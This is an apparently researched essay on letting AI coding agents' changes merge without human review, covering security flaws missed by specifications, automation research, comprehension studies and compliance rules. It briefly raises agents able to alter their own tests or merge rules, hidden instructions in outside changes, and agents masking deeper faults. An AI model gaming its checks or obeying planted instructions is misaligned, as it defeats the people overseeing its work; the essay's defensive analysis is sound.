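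The team also requires the program to check the format of incoming data. This helps defend against some attacks, but it wouldn't stop the one on the reset page, because a token from the wrong account still has the right format.

Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product, and some outsiders are testing it. He also reports that Codex copied poor patterns already in the code, and that engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they had background agents propose the repairs. He doesn't know how coherent the design will remain over several years, and he warns against assuming that other teams would get the same results without similar investment.

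His account includes no security results. Even a record with no security incidents would be hard to apply to a public website, because most of this product's users are colleagues, and outsiders have had little chance to attack it.

Neither team has removed people completely. OpenAI's engineers check whether the product does what they wanted, and StrongDM's engineers design the scenarios and watch the scores. Both teams are therefore likely to notice a product that doesn't work, but nobody is responsible for noticing that the code lacks a security check.

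### When leaving people out is defensible

Willison (2026) quotes the Claude Code team, which calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. Asking those two questions is a sensible way to decide which changes can merge without a person reading them.

The specification has to state precisely what must happen and what must never happen. "People can finish a password reset on another device" covers only what must happen. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* recommends giving an agent a list of things it must leave alone, which helps prevent ordinary mistakes. For security, the list also needs rules such as "a token must never change the password of another account".

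The agent that writes the code must not be able to alter the tests, choose which ones run or edit the rules for merging. The tests also have to cover more than the requested result. Kelly, writing for the vendor Waxell, cites 1Password's finding that 20.1% of the AI-written security patches that worked also changed the application's behaviour in ways that a test for the vulnerability alone would miss. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* asks how much testing counts as thorough. Nobody has a general answer, so a team has to plan for the tests to miss something.

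If no person reviews the code, any flaws that get through must do little damage. The damage depends on what the code can reach, so one line in a login system can do more harm than a thousand on a help page.

Finally, the team must be able to reverse the effects quickly, as well as the code, though this offers little protection against latent flaws.

There is no complete defence against hidden instructions, so a team should also be wary of merging a stranger's change without a person reading it, even when the change meets all four conditions.

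Requiring a person to approve the correction of a misspelled word in a user guide would waste time. The specification is exact, and a program outside the agent's control can confirm that nothing else changed. The worst likely result is a confused reader, and the team can republish the page in minutes.

Some documentation edits are riskier. A guide may contain a command that readers copy and run, and an attacker who changed the web address in it could make them install malicious software. In Lopopolo's repository, the documentation also tells agents how to write code, so a bad edit could affect many later changes. The team should let a documentation edit merge unread only if it doesn't change any commands, links or instructions to agents.

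Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to change payment authorisation, the step that decides whether a payment may go ahead. The engineer wants customers to be able to retry a timed-out payment without re-entering their card details. The agent stores the bank's approval and uses it for the retry, but the program doesn't check that the amount is still the same. An attacker could get approval for a $10 order, add $1,000 of goods to the basket and retry, and the shop would treat the larger order as paid.

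Honest customers retry with the same basket, so scenarios based on them all pass. The team could test for a changed amount if somebody thought of it, but the change would still fail the conditions about damage and reversal. Thieves could repeat a trick like this many times before anyone noticed. The shop can restore its old code in minutes, but it can't easily recover goods that have left the warehouse.

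By the earlier formula, if p is 0.6% and a person catches half of the remaining flaws, a review prevents 60 cents of expected damage when a flaw would cost $200, and $1,500 when it would cost $500,000. A flaw is surely less likely in a spelling correction, which widens the gap. Monperrus would presumably send the payment change to a person too. The approver might still miss the flaw, so the team should require both the test and the approval.

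### Attacks that nobody put in the specification

Critics of unreviewed merging reply that a specification can rule out only the attacks its writers thought of. The engineer at the shop was thinking about timeouts, so she wrote nothing about a changed basket. An agent that builds exactly what she specified will repeat her omission, and so will tests that check only her specification. Stanford Law School makes the related point that tests are useful because the person writing them brings different assumptions and oversights from the person who wrote the code.

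Defenders can answer that human reviewers often don't think of the attack either. In Braz and colleagues' first experiment, most people who reviewed code with a missing range check never noticed the problem. The objection therefore supports adding more checks, and human review is only one option.

A team can also write broader rules. "An approval may be used only once, for the order and amount that the bank approved" would stop the changed-basket attack. It would also stop someone from using one approval for two orders, even if the rule's author never imagined that attack. Imitation services like StrongDM's could let AI attackers try thousands of attacks an hour without risking real money. McCarthy mentions testing dangerous failures but doesn't describe agents acting as attackers.

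Broad rules and AI attackers both work only if someone has written down what counts as a violation. If only the shop's staff know that large refunds need a manager's approval, a test can't enforce the rule, and an AI attacker that obtained a large refund without approval would have no basis for reporting a flaw. Lopopolo writes that anything Codex can't access while it works "effectively doesn't exist" for it.

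Monperrus's exception for requirements that no agent has seen is meant for cases like this. But a team can use it only if somebody realises that a requirement is missing.

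## What people stop knowing when they stop reading code

People notice that a requirement is missing because they already know how the product should work. Programmers have learned much of this by reading each other's changes, and the developers in Bacchelli and Bird's study said sharing knowledge was one purpose of review. An engineer on the loop needs the same knowledge when customers start reporting hijacked accounts. She has to decide which change to suspect, what she can safely switch off and what else depends on it. If agents have written and reviewed all the code since she joined, she may never have had a reason to learn how the system fits together.

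### Operators with the hardest cases and the least practice

Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before it reached software. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over usually requires more skill than normal operation, because something unusual has gone wrong, but the operator now gets hardly any practice.

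People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they forget what they rarely use. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge describes operators of manually run plants who arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system must make decisions without that preparation.

The damage may take a generation to show. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that those people's successors wouldn't have the same skills. Many of the engineers who now supervise coding agents also learned by writing code, so a team's current results may not last after those engineers leave.

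In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment on how people recover when automation fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists) and varied how much control people kept. Then the expert system failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with a poorer understanding of the situation, and people who had kept more control lost less of that understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the task to passively following it.

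*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) compared ten levels of automation, from manual control to full automation, in a task where 30 students had to eliminate boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. Students dealt with more boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out than when the computer also helped choose the strategy. This result applies to normal operation rather than recovery from automation failure, and the task was very different from software development. But it gives some support to having people decide how a change should work before an agent writes it.

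Kaber and Endsley also treat someone as out of the loop if their job is only to accept or reject what a computer does. By that standard, even an engineer who must approve every agent-written change before it merges is out of the loop. She probably started losing knowledge of the code when she stopped writing it, and reading diffs preserves only some of that knowledge.

Software is easier to shut down safely than many of the systems in this research. Bainbridge's hardest cases are processes that nobody can simply shut down, such as an aircraft in flight. An engineer can switch off a password-reset page and spend the afternoon reading its code, but switching off the whole login system locks out every customer.

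Automation can also hide a problem until it is severe. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot didn't realise anything was wrong until the autopilot could no longer compensate and the aircraft fell thousands of feet. An agent that keeps fixing the symptoms of a deeper fault could hide that fault in the same way.

### Whether anyone needs to understand the whole code base

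A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. InfoQ reports that the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code base, and the article's headline adds that nobody needs one. According to *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, an anonymous commentary by claudenews (2026), the team's reason is that Claude can explain whichever part an engineer needs at the time.

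Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, gave a related reason at a conference. According to the organiser, AI Engineer (2026), he regards existing code as a specification, and sometimes the only complete one. An agent can therefore rewrite a program without anyone having to remember everything it does, provided the program has a good test suite. This makes sense for behaviour the team wants to keep, but if the code is the specification, a faithful rewrite would also preserve the reset page's missing check.

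The team is surely right that a complete mental model is too much to ask. Large code bases such as Linux and Firefox have long depended on people who each understood a part. For security, it matters more whether somebody understands each part that could do serious harm. Anthropic seems to agree, since its *Running an AI-native engineering org* still calls for domain experts to review trust boundaries and security-sensitive code. But a new engineer who never reads the login code is unlikely to become one of those experts.

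The commentary by claudenews objects that "nobody needs to" is a much stronger claim than "we can usually manage without". It also asks how the team would detect a confident mistake when the same model writes the code and explains it. The source is weak, but its question is good because models tend to repeat each other's errors. An agent that overlooked the need to compare the token with the address may not mention the omission when it explains the page.

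The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quotes, raised a different worry in July 2026. Before agents, anyone who wanted to change a colleague's storage code usually had to read it and ask questions, which slowed the work. Ronacher thinks much of that delay was waste, but that some of it helped colleagues discover whether they still agreed about how the system worked. If two engineers each get a private explanation from an agent, they can come away with different ideas of how the system works and not find out until something breaks.

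### When the developer becomes the main human reader

Michaela Greiler, who co-wrote the Microsoft paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, thinks agents are turning peer review into self-review. Her *From Peer Review to Self-Review* describes a developer who gives an agent a task, inspects the result, asks questions, requests changes and decides when the work is good enough. By the time a colleague sees the change, the developer who directed the agent has already done the first detailed human review.

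Greiler considers this partly an improvement. The developer already has the context that a colleague would need time to reconstruct, and can review the work while it is still in progress. Self-review also avoids arguments. Greiler cites a study of 154 developers in which 77% said they experienced interpersonal conflict during code review at least sometimes.

However, the developer also shaped the assumptions behind the work. The code, the tests and a separate AI review can all repeat a mistake in her request, as with the reset page. Greiler adds that the agent's explanation may repeat it too, so she can question the agent at length and become more confident without finding the mistake.

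Greiler suggests asking the agent why the work might be wrong. The engineer who wanted the new reset page would do better to ask, "What does this page assume about the token, and when would that be false?" than "Does the server check the token properly?", which invites reassurance. Greiler bases this advice on experiments in which telling people to consider the opposite of their view reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. Those experiments weren't about code, but the advice takes almost no effort to follow.

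She also proposes a simple test, which is whether the developer can explain how the important parts of the change work and where they could fail. A developer who can't should bring in another person. Some developers would evidently fail this test. *The "I don't know, Claude wrote this" pandemic*, from manager.dev, takes its title from an answer developers give when asked by colleagues about their own pull requests.

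Even if one developer passes the test, she may be the only person who could. If she is on holiday when the accounts are hijacked, her colleagues have to start from the beginning. Houck (2026) notes in *What are code reviews even for?* that Meta's RADAR team, which works on automatic approval, acknowledges that knowledge transfer could suffer as automation expands and recommends that companies monitor it.

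### What experiments have found

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people understand code an AI wrote for them. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method by hand, produced another with an AI chat, and read the description of a third without writing anything. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one, and asked participants to find them. Participants didn't know the test was coming, so they had no reason to study the code unusually closely.

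On average, people finished the test 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors when they had written the code themselves than when they had used AI assistance. Producing the AI-assisted code had taken them significantly less time, but extra work later used up part of that saving. Those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well.

These differences are modest, and a single method is quick to relearn. But the participants used a chat window, and a coding agent leaves a person with less to do. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent group scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for.

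AI may also slow the learning of new skills. In a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and hadn't finished the learning task significantly faster, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). People who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. But they chose to delegate, so delegation may not explain all of the difference.

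Smaller studies have had mixed results. Qiao and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot helped 15 people complete tasks in an existing code base without improving their understanding of it, although those who checked Copilot's work often understood more. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major overall difference in comprehension among 21 people, but those who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had access to it.

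All of these experiments compare ways of producing code, so none tests the choice a team makes when it stops requiring approval, which is whether engineers review an agent's changes. In Qiao's study, people who checked more often understood more, which suggests that reading the code helps, but they may simply have been more curious. The experiments also test comprehension rather than recovery from an incident, where the engineer would normally have an agent to help.

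### Whether an explanation on request can replace review

Defenders of the Claude Code team's view can reply that a test without AI measures the wrong thing, because the AI will be there when something breaks. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports that ten developers said they understood more after talking through their own approach with an AI and comparing it with the alternatives it offered, but it warns against taking the AI's comparison as settled. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant. Both papers rely on what engineers report, and people can easily overestimate how well they understand something.

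Once customers have reported hijacked accounts, an agent might well find the cause sooner than a colleague who only vaguely remembers the code. The agent can read every recent change in minutes, and it has a symptom to investigate. What people learn by reviewing code is probably more valuable before anyone has noticed a problem.

At that stage, the engineer has to know what to ask. Asking "How does password reset work?" could get an accurate answer that doesn't mention the missing check. Asking "Can a token from one account change another account's password?" would probably expose the flaw, but an engineer who thinks of that question has almost found it.

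Bainbridge also suspected that operators might learn little from a display so clear that they didn't need to think about it, because research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have to work out what it means. A fluent explanation from an agent could have the same drawback.

An AI can make people do more of the thinking. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 learners to an ordinary assistant, an AI teacher that wouldn't supply complete solutions, or an environment with the same restriction and a workbench for running and fixing code. The group with the workbench learned the most. But an engineer wants the answer immediately during an incident, so a team would have to use such a tool beforehand.

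A company could test whether an agent's explanations can replace review by randomly assigning engineers to two groups for a few months. One group would review the changes that agents make to a service, and the other would read none of them but could ask an agent anything. Both groups would then handle the same staged incidents with an agent's help, while researchers recorded how long they took to find the cause and how often they made things worse.

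The test should include some incidents in which the agent's explanation is wrong. If both groups did equally well even in those, an explanation on request would be a good replacement for what people learn from review. If the reviewers did better only when the agent was wrong, the value of their knowledge would depend on how often agents are wrong in real incidents.

The researchers should also ask engineers how well they think they understand the service, because overconfident people may not ask for an explanation. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a 14-programmer study designed to measure both perceived and actual understanding of an agent's code.

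### Other ways to learn the system

Some teams discuss the design before an agent starts writing code. A colleague can then learn why the change exists and question its assumptions, for example by asking whose token the new page will accept. This takes much less time than reading hundreds of lines of code, but the colleague doesn't learn whether the agent built what they agreed on.

The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends pair programming with an agent, in which a senior and a junior engineer work on the same change. The junior engineer sees how the senior one frames the problem and weighs alternatives. This occupies two people, so a team with 48 changes a day could do it for only a few.

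Thoughtworks also suggests that teams periodically read agent-written code together, to understand it rather than to find bugs. If 24 changes a day merge without human approval, that is 120 in a five-day week, and a team that reads six of them together covers only 5%. The team should therefore choose code where a person might have to step in quickly, such as the login system. AI-written summaries, which Thoughtworks suggests too, could cover all 120 changes, but people may remember little of them for the reason Bainbridge gave.

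Greiler is developing a method called SCOPE (Staged Code Oversight with Proportional Escalation) that keeps peer review but changes its purpose. The developer who directed the agent does most of the detailed checking. Colleagues then challenge the main assumptions and learn about the change, reading the code closely only when necessary. The depth of their review depends on the risk and on how much the team needs to understand. A risk tier alone isn't enough to set that depth, because a low-risk change can introduce a structure that everyone will later have to build on. Neither Greiler nor Thoughtworks gives measurements of how well these methods preserve knowledge.

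Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. A software team could have each engineer regularly fix a bug without an agent, and could rehearse incidents on a copy of the product. Bainbridge warned that no simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of, so the practice should teach general ways of investigating unfamiliar problems. Rehearsals would also let the team track what it is losing. It could plant a different flaw in the login code every few months and time how long the engineer on duty takes to find it, with and without an agent.

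## Who answers for a change, and what the rules require

If attackers take over accounts through the faulty reset page, customers will want to know who let the flaw through. An engineer asked for the page, an agent wrote it, an AI reviewer reported no problems, and a colleague may have approved the merge. People often use the word "review" for three different jobs: detecting a flaw, authorising a change and answering for the harm.

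An AI can do the first. If it finds that the server never compares the token with the address, its warning is as useful as a person's.

Authorising a change means deciding, on the organisation's behalf, that it may merge. An organisation can authorise changes one at a time or in advance. A manager who lets spelling corrections merge automatically has authorised every correction that meets her rule, including those she will never see.

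Answering for the harm a change causes means explaining the decision afterwards, putting things right and bearing the consequences. An agent can draft the explanation and write the fix, but it can't pay compensation, lose its job or face a court, so people and companies still have to answer for the change. But the person who answers for it doesn't have to have read it.

### Which rules require a human

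The standards and laws that software companies meet most often treat these jobs differently.

| Rule | Must a person read the code? | Must a person approve the change? |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, for payment-card data | No, the review may be automatic | "Authorized parties" must approve it, and guidance from 2025 reserves formal approval for people |
| SLSA source track, Level 4 | Yes, as part of a two-person review | Yes, two people must agree to it |
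| NIST Secure Software Development Framework 1.1 | No, the organisation chooses people, tools or both | Not specified |
| SOC 2 | Not specified | The company must approve changes, but decides how |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Not specified | Not specified |

The online shop with the flawed retry feature would have to follow PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. Under Requirement 6.2.3, reproduced in WithPCI's *Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released into production*, a company must review its own software for vulnerabilities before release. The review can be manual, automated or both.

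Requirement 6.2.3.1, copied in WithPCI's *If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, adds duties for manual review. The reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the author, and management must approve the change. "Management" can be anyone with formal accountability for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A manual review of human-written code therefore involves three people, while a fully automated review has none of these requirements. This gives companies an odd incentive to drop their human reviewers, since they could then meet 6.2.3 with fewer people.

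But the shop would still need someone to authorise the change. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Merchants* (2024), a self-assessment form, lists "documented change approval by authorized parties" among the procedures for changing live systems. This wording doesn't require an authorised party to be human.

The PCI Security Standards Council's later guidance, *AI Principles* (Jamieson, 2025), states that AI systems can't take on responsibility and so shouldn't give management-level approvals. AI may write, test and deploy software, but a company shouldn't automate the whole process from creation to release, and one person must be responsible for what the AI does.

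This still allows a human on the loop. The guidance lets an AI system inform an approval decision and carry it out. For security patches, a responsible person may approve each system separately or give a blanket approval, depending on the risk. If an assessor accepted the same reasoning for ordinary code, a person could authorise a whole class of changes in advance. But the principles are only guidance and don't cover that case.

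### Two people, or two accounts

The strictest rule in the table comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a voluntary framework that lets software producers show how they made their code. At the highest level of its *Source* track, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an AI can't take the place of either one.

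The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an agent opens a pull request from its own account and one engineer approves it, only one trusted person has agreed. A second trusted person must also review it, and the rule doesn't exclude the engineer who gave the agent its task. For the reset page, the engineer who wanted it and one colleague would be enough. This protects against one person secretly changing the product, a main purpose of the rule, but it offers less protection against a mistake in the engineer's own request.

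SLSA also requires both people to approve the final version, so if an agent repairs a failed test after they have approved, they have to review the repair too. The two-person rule is a "must", but reviews only "should" cover security, so two people could meet the requirement without discussing security at all.

An organisation may exempt "trusted robots" from two-person review when they merge changes. The examples are Dependabot, which updates outside libraries, and bots that move code between repositories. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and code that no single person can influence. A coding agent fits this exception badly because one engineer, even if she can't alter its program, can change what it produces by writing a different prompt. The exception would then let her get a change merged without a second person's review, which the rule is meant to prevent.

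Two-party review is harder to enforce than to define. According to *Requirements Mapping*, the documentation for a SLSA tool, the tool checks for it by reading a repository's settings, which must require at least one approval and a review from the code's owners, among other things. These settings don't show whether the approvals came from people, which matters now that Copilot's approval can count.

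### Rules that leave the choice to the company

NIST, the US standards agency, published version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework in 2022. Under it, an organisation decides whether to use code review, code analysis or both. The framework defines code review as a person looking directly at the code, and code analysis as the use of tools, with or without a person. The organisation then has to record the problems it finds and decide what to do about them. A team that relied entirely on AI reviewers could follow this practice if it kept those records.

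SOC 2 is an audit report that business customers often request from software suppliers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria. The change management criterion, CC8.1, requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes, but doesn't specify who approves them. The company describes its own controls, and an independent auditor judges whether they are suitable. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

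The company's wording therefore matters a lot. If its description promises that "an engineer other than the author approves every change", each merge that only an AI approved is a failure of that control. The company could instead write that an agent approves low-risk changes under a policy signed by the head of security. The auditor would have to decide whether that policy is adequate, and would probably want to know who can edit it and how the company checks the agent's decisions.

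No company seems to have announced that it passed an audit in which an AI's approval replaced a person's. Some may have passed one without announcing it, since SOC 2 reports usually go only to customers and others who agree to keep them confidential. Meta excludes code covered by financial-reporting law from automatic approval. Until there are public examples, a team would be wise to ask its auditor before changing its approval rule.

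The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and test and review their security regularly. Most of these duties start in December 2027. Somebody has to sign a declaration that the whole product complies, but the Act doesn't require a person to read each change.

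A flaw like the one on the reset page isn't a known vulnerability until somebody finds it. The duty to test and review removes much of the advantage a manufacturer might gain from not looking. The Act also makes the manufacturer responsible, whoever or whatever reviewed the code. The Act wouldn't normally cover a page that belongs only to a website, but it could if the page supported an app or device that the company sells.

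Article 14 of another EU law, the AI Act, doesn't normally apply to AI code reviewers. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. High-risk systems are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or policing, and the list doesn't include code review.

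Article 14 may apply in unusual cases. A company that used an AI reviewer's findings to evaluate its engineers' performance could bring the system under the rules on employment. The product under review may also be high-risk. If a team builds software that ranks job applicants, Article 14 requires that people can oversee the ranking, which is different from reading every change to the software's code.

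### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Companies can also add human approval that no law requires, usually after something has gone wrong. Amazon is the best-known example from 2026, but reports conflict about what it did.

Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, about outages at Amazon's online shop. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

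In a statement, Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) compares this account with leaked documents. The Financial Times had seen two versions of the briefing note, the later of which omitted the reference to generative AI. CNBC had reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's infrastructure, planned "controlled friction" for changes to its most critical parts. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme for about 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers.

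These accounts may be compatible. Amazon denied adding an approval rule for engineers who use AI, while Treadwell's note described extra precautions for important systems, which could apply to every change, whoever wrote it. The claim about senior sign-off remains disputed, so it shouldn't be used as an example of a large company's decision. There is better evidence that Amazon slowed changes to its most important systems. For security, it makes sense to base extra precautions on the system a change affects, because people as well as AI can write code that exposes every account.

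Amazon says it added human review after a December 2025 disruption to one cloud service in one region, which customers use to see their costs. It attributes the disruption to a role with the wrong access permissions, and says its new safeguards include "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents. It also quotes an employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without human intervention. Amazon rejects the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected its cloud business.

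Reviewing who may access live systems can limit the damage an agent does, but it doesn't check the code. All of these incidents were also outages, which people notice within hours. Amazon has published nothing to show whether its precautions reduced them, and we can conclude even less about latent flaws.

Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates Amazon's two statements to about 20 February and 11 March. In both, Amazon attributes the failure to "user error" but also acknowledges weaknesses in its systems. In the March case, a person was the first to get the blame, even though an AI tool gave bad advice, a wiki was out of date, and Amazon's systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

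### Whether a named approver takes more care

Supporters of human approval think people are more careful when they know they will have to answer for a decision. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* argues that the developer who clicks "Merge" is accountable for the code, even if a model wrote part of it. GitHub sees the pull request as a social contract under which nothing ships until a person is willing to take responsibility for it.

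The post quotes Jon Wiggins, a machine-learning engineer, who says he is responsible for cleaning up an agent's code "before my name shows up in git blame". The git blame command shows who last changed each line of a program. His remark illustrates how attaching names to code might make people more careful, since he expects colleagues to find his name next to the fault.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors from over-relying on an automated aid when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The participants weren't reviewing code. The result also depends on what people are accountable for, and an engineer whose manager mainly asks why the queue is so long may feel accountable for speed.

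GitHub's position has become harder to apply since it was published. If a repository accepts Copilot's approval and merges automatically, nobody clicks "Merge". Whoever turned on those settings would then presumably be accountable. That could work, but this person approved a procedure and may know nothing about the reset page.

Reviewers seem to want an identifiable person to be responsible for an AI-written change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, nearly four-fifths of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Their willingness to review one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, and evidence beyond the usual automatic tests. They also wanted a contributor who would respond to questions and a person who would take responsibility after the merge.

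The paper calls the absence of these things "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to supply whatever the contributor left out. In the survey, 77.8% of respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. A contributor can now produce a polished description and a set of tests in minutes, so neither is much evidence that a person has understood the change.

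The respondents volunteered, and those most annoyed by AI-written changes may have been the most eager to answer. But their complaint shows a weakness in holding the person who merges a change accountable for it. If a stranger sends an agent's work to an open-source project and never replies to questions, the maintainer who merges it has to explain, test and repair it. GitHub also tells developers that they are responsible for the code they commit, but a project has little power over somebody who has disappeared.

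*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose them, and 74% required human involvement. So about 87 of the repositories examined, fewer than one in ten, required human involvement.

### When the approver only absorbs the blame

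Critics reply that putting a person's name on a change can protect the organisation without protecting its customers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made this argument about automated systems in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

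One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

An engineer who approves the reset page because every tick is green is in a similar position. The tick beside the AI review shows that the AI reported no problems, but she may think it means the AI checked whose token it was. After the attack, the log will show her name and the time she clicked, but probably not that 30 other changes were waiting.

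Ben Green makes a related criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can make matters worse, because the promise of human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and moves the blame from the institution to the person using the algorithm.

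Code review differs from the decisions Green studied in ways that favour the human. A reviewer can run the program, write a test for a suspected flaw and ask the author about it. The criticism is strongest where approvers cannot do these things. If one engineer had to approve all 48 daily changes from the earlier example, she would have ten minutes for each, with no breaks or time for her own work.

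Mandatory approval can still be defended if the company gives its approvers more time. But an organisation that needs a name for its records can get one with much less effort, and an auditor who checks only that an approval exists won't notice the difference. PCI DSS goes a little further by warning, in the notes to its rule on manual reviews, that reviewing code is tiring. It recommends reviewing small amounts at a time, choosing reviewers who know the application and checking their workload, but a company can pass an assessment without following these recommendations.

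Green would require institutions to show that people can perform the oversight before relying on it. For a software team, this would mean measuring how many planted flaws its approvers catch under their normal workload. If they catch hardly any, the company shouldn't tell customers or auditors that human approval protects against security flaws, though it could still truthfully say that a second person agreed to each change.

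Which person the company holds responsible also matters. The PCI Security Standards Council wants a single individual to be ultimately responsible for an AI system. If that individual is an engineer who can't change the deadlines, the number of approvals or the AI reviewer's settings, the result is the situation Elish describes. It makes more sense to choose the manager who controls those things and can switch the system off. The approver would then answer for something narrower, such as whether she made the checks she recorded.

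A useful record would include those checks. An investigator learns very little from the word "Approved" beside the reset page. A note such as "Tried a token from one account on another, and the server refused it" shows what the approver did, and she couldn't have honestly written it about the faulty page. Writing such a note for every change would take too long, but a team could require one whenever a change affects who can get into an account.
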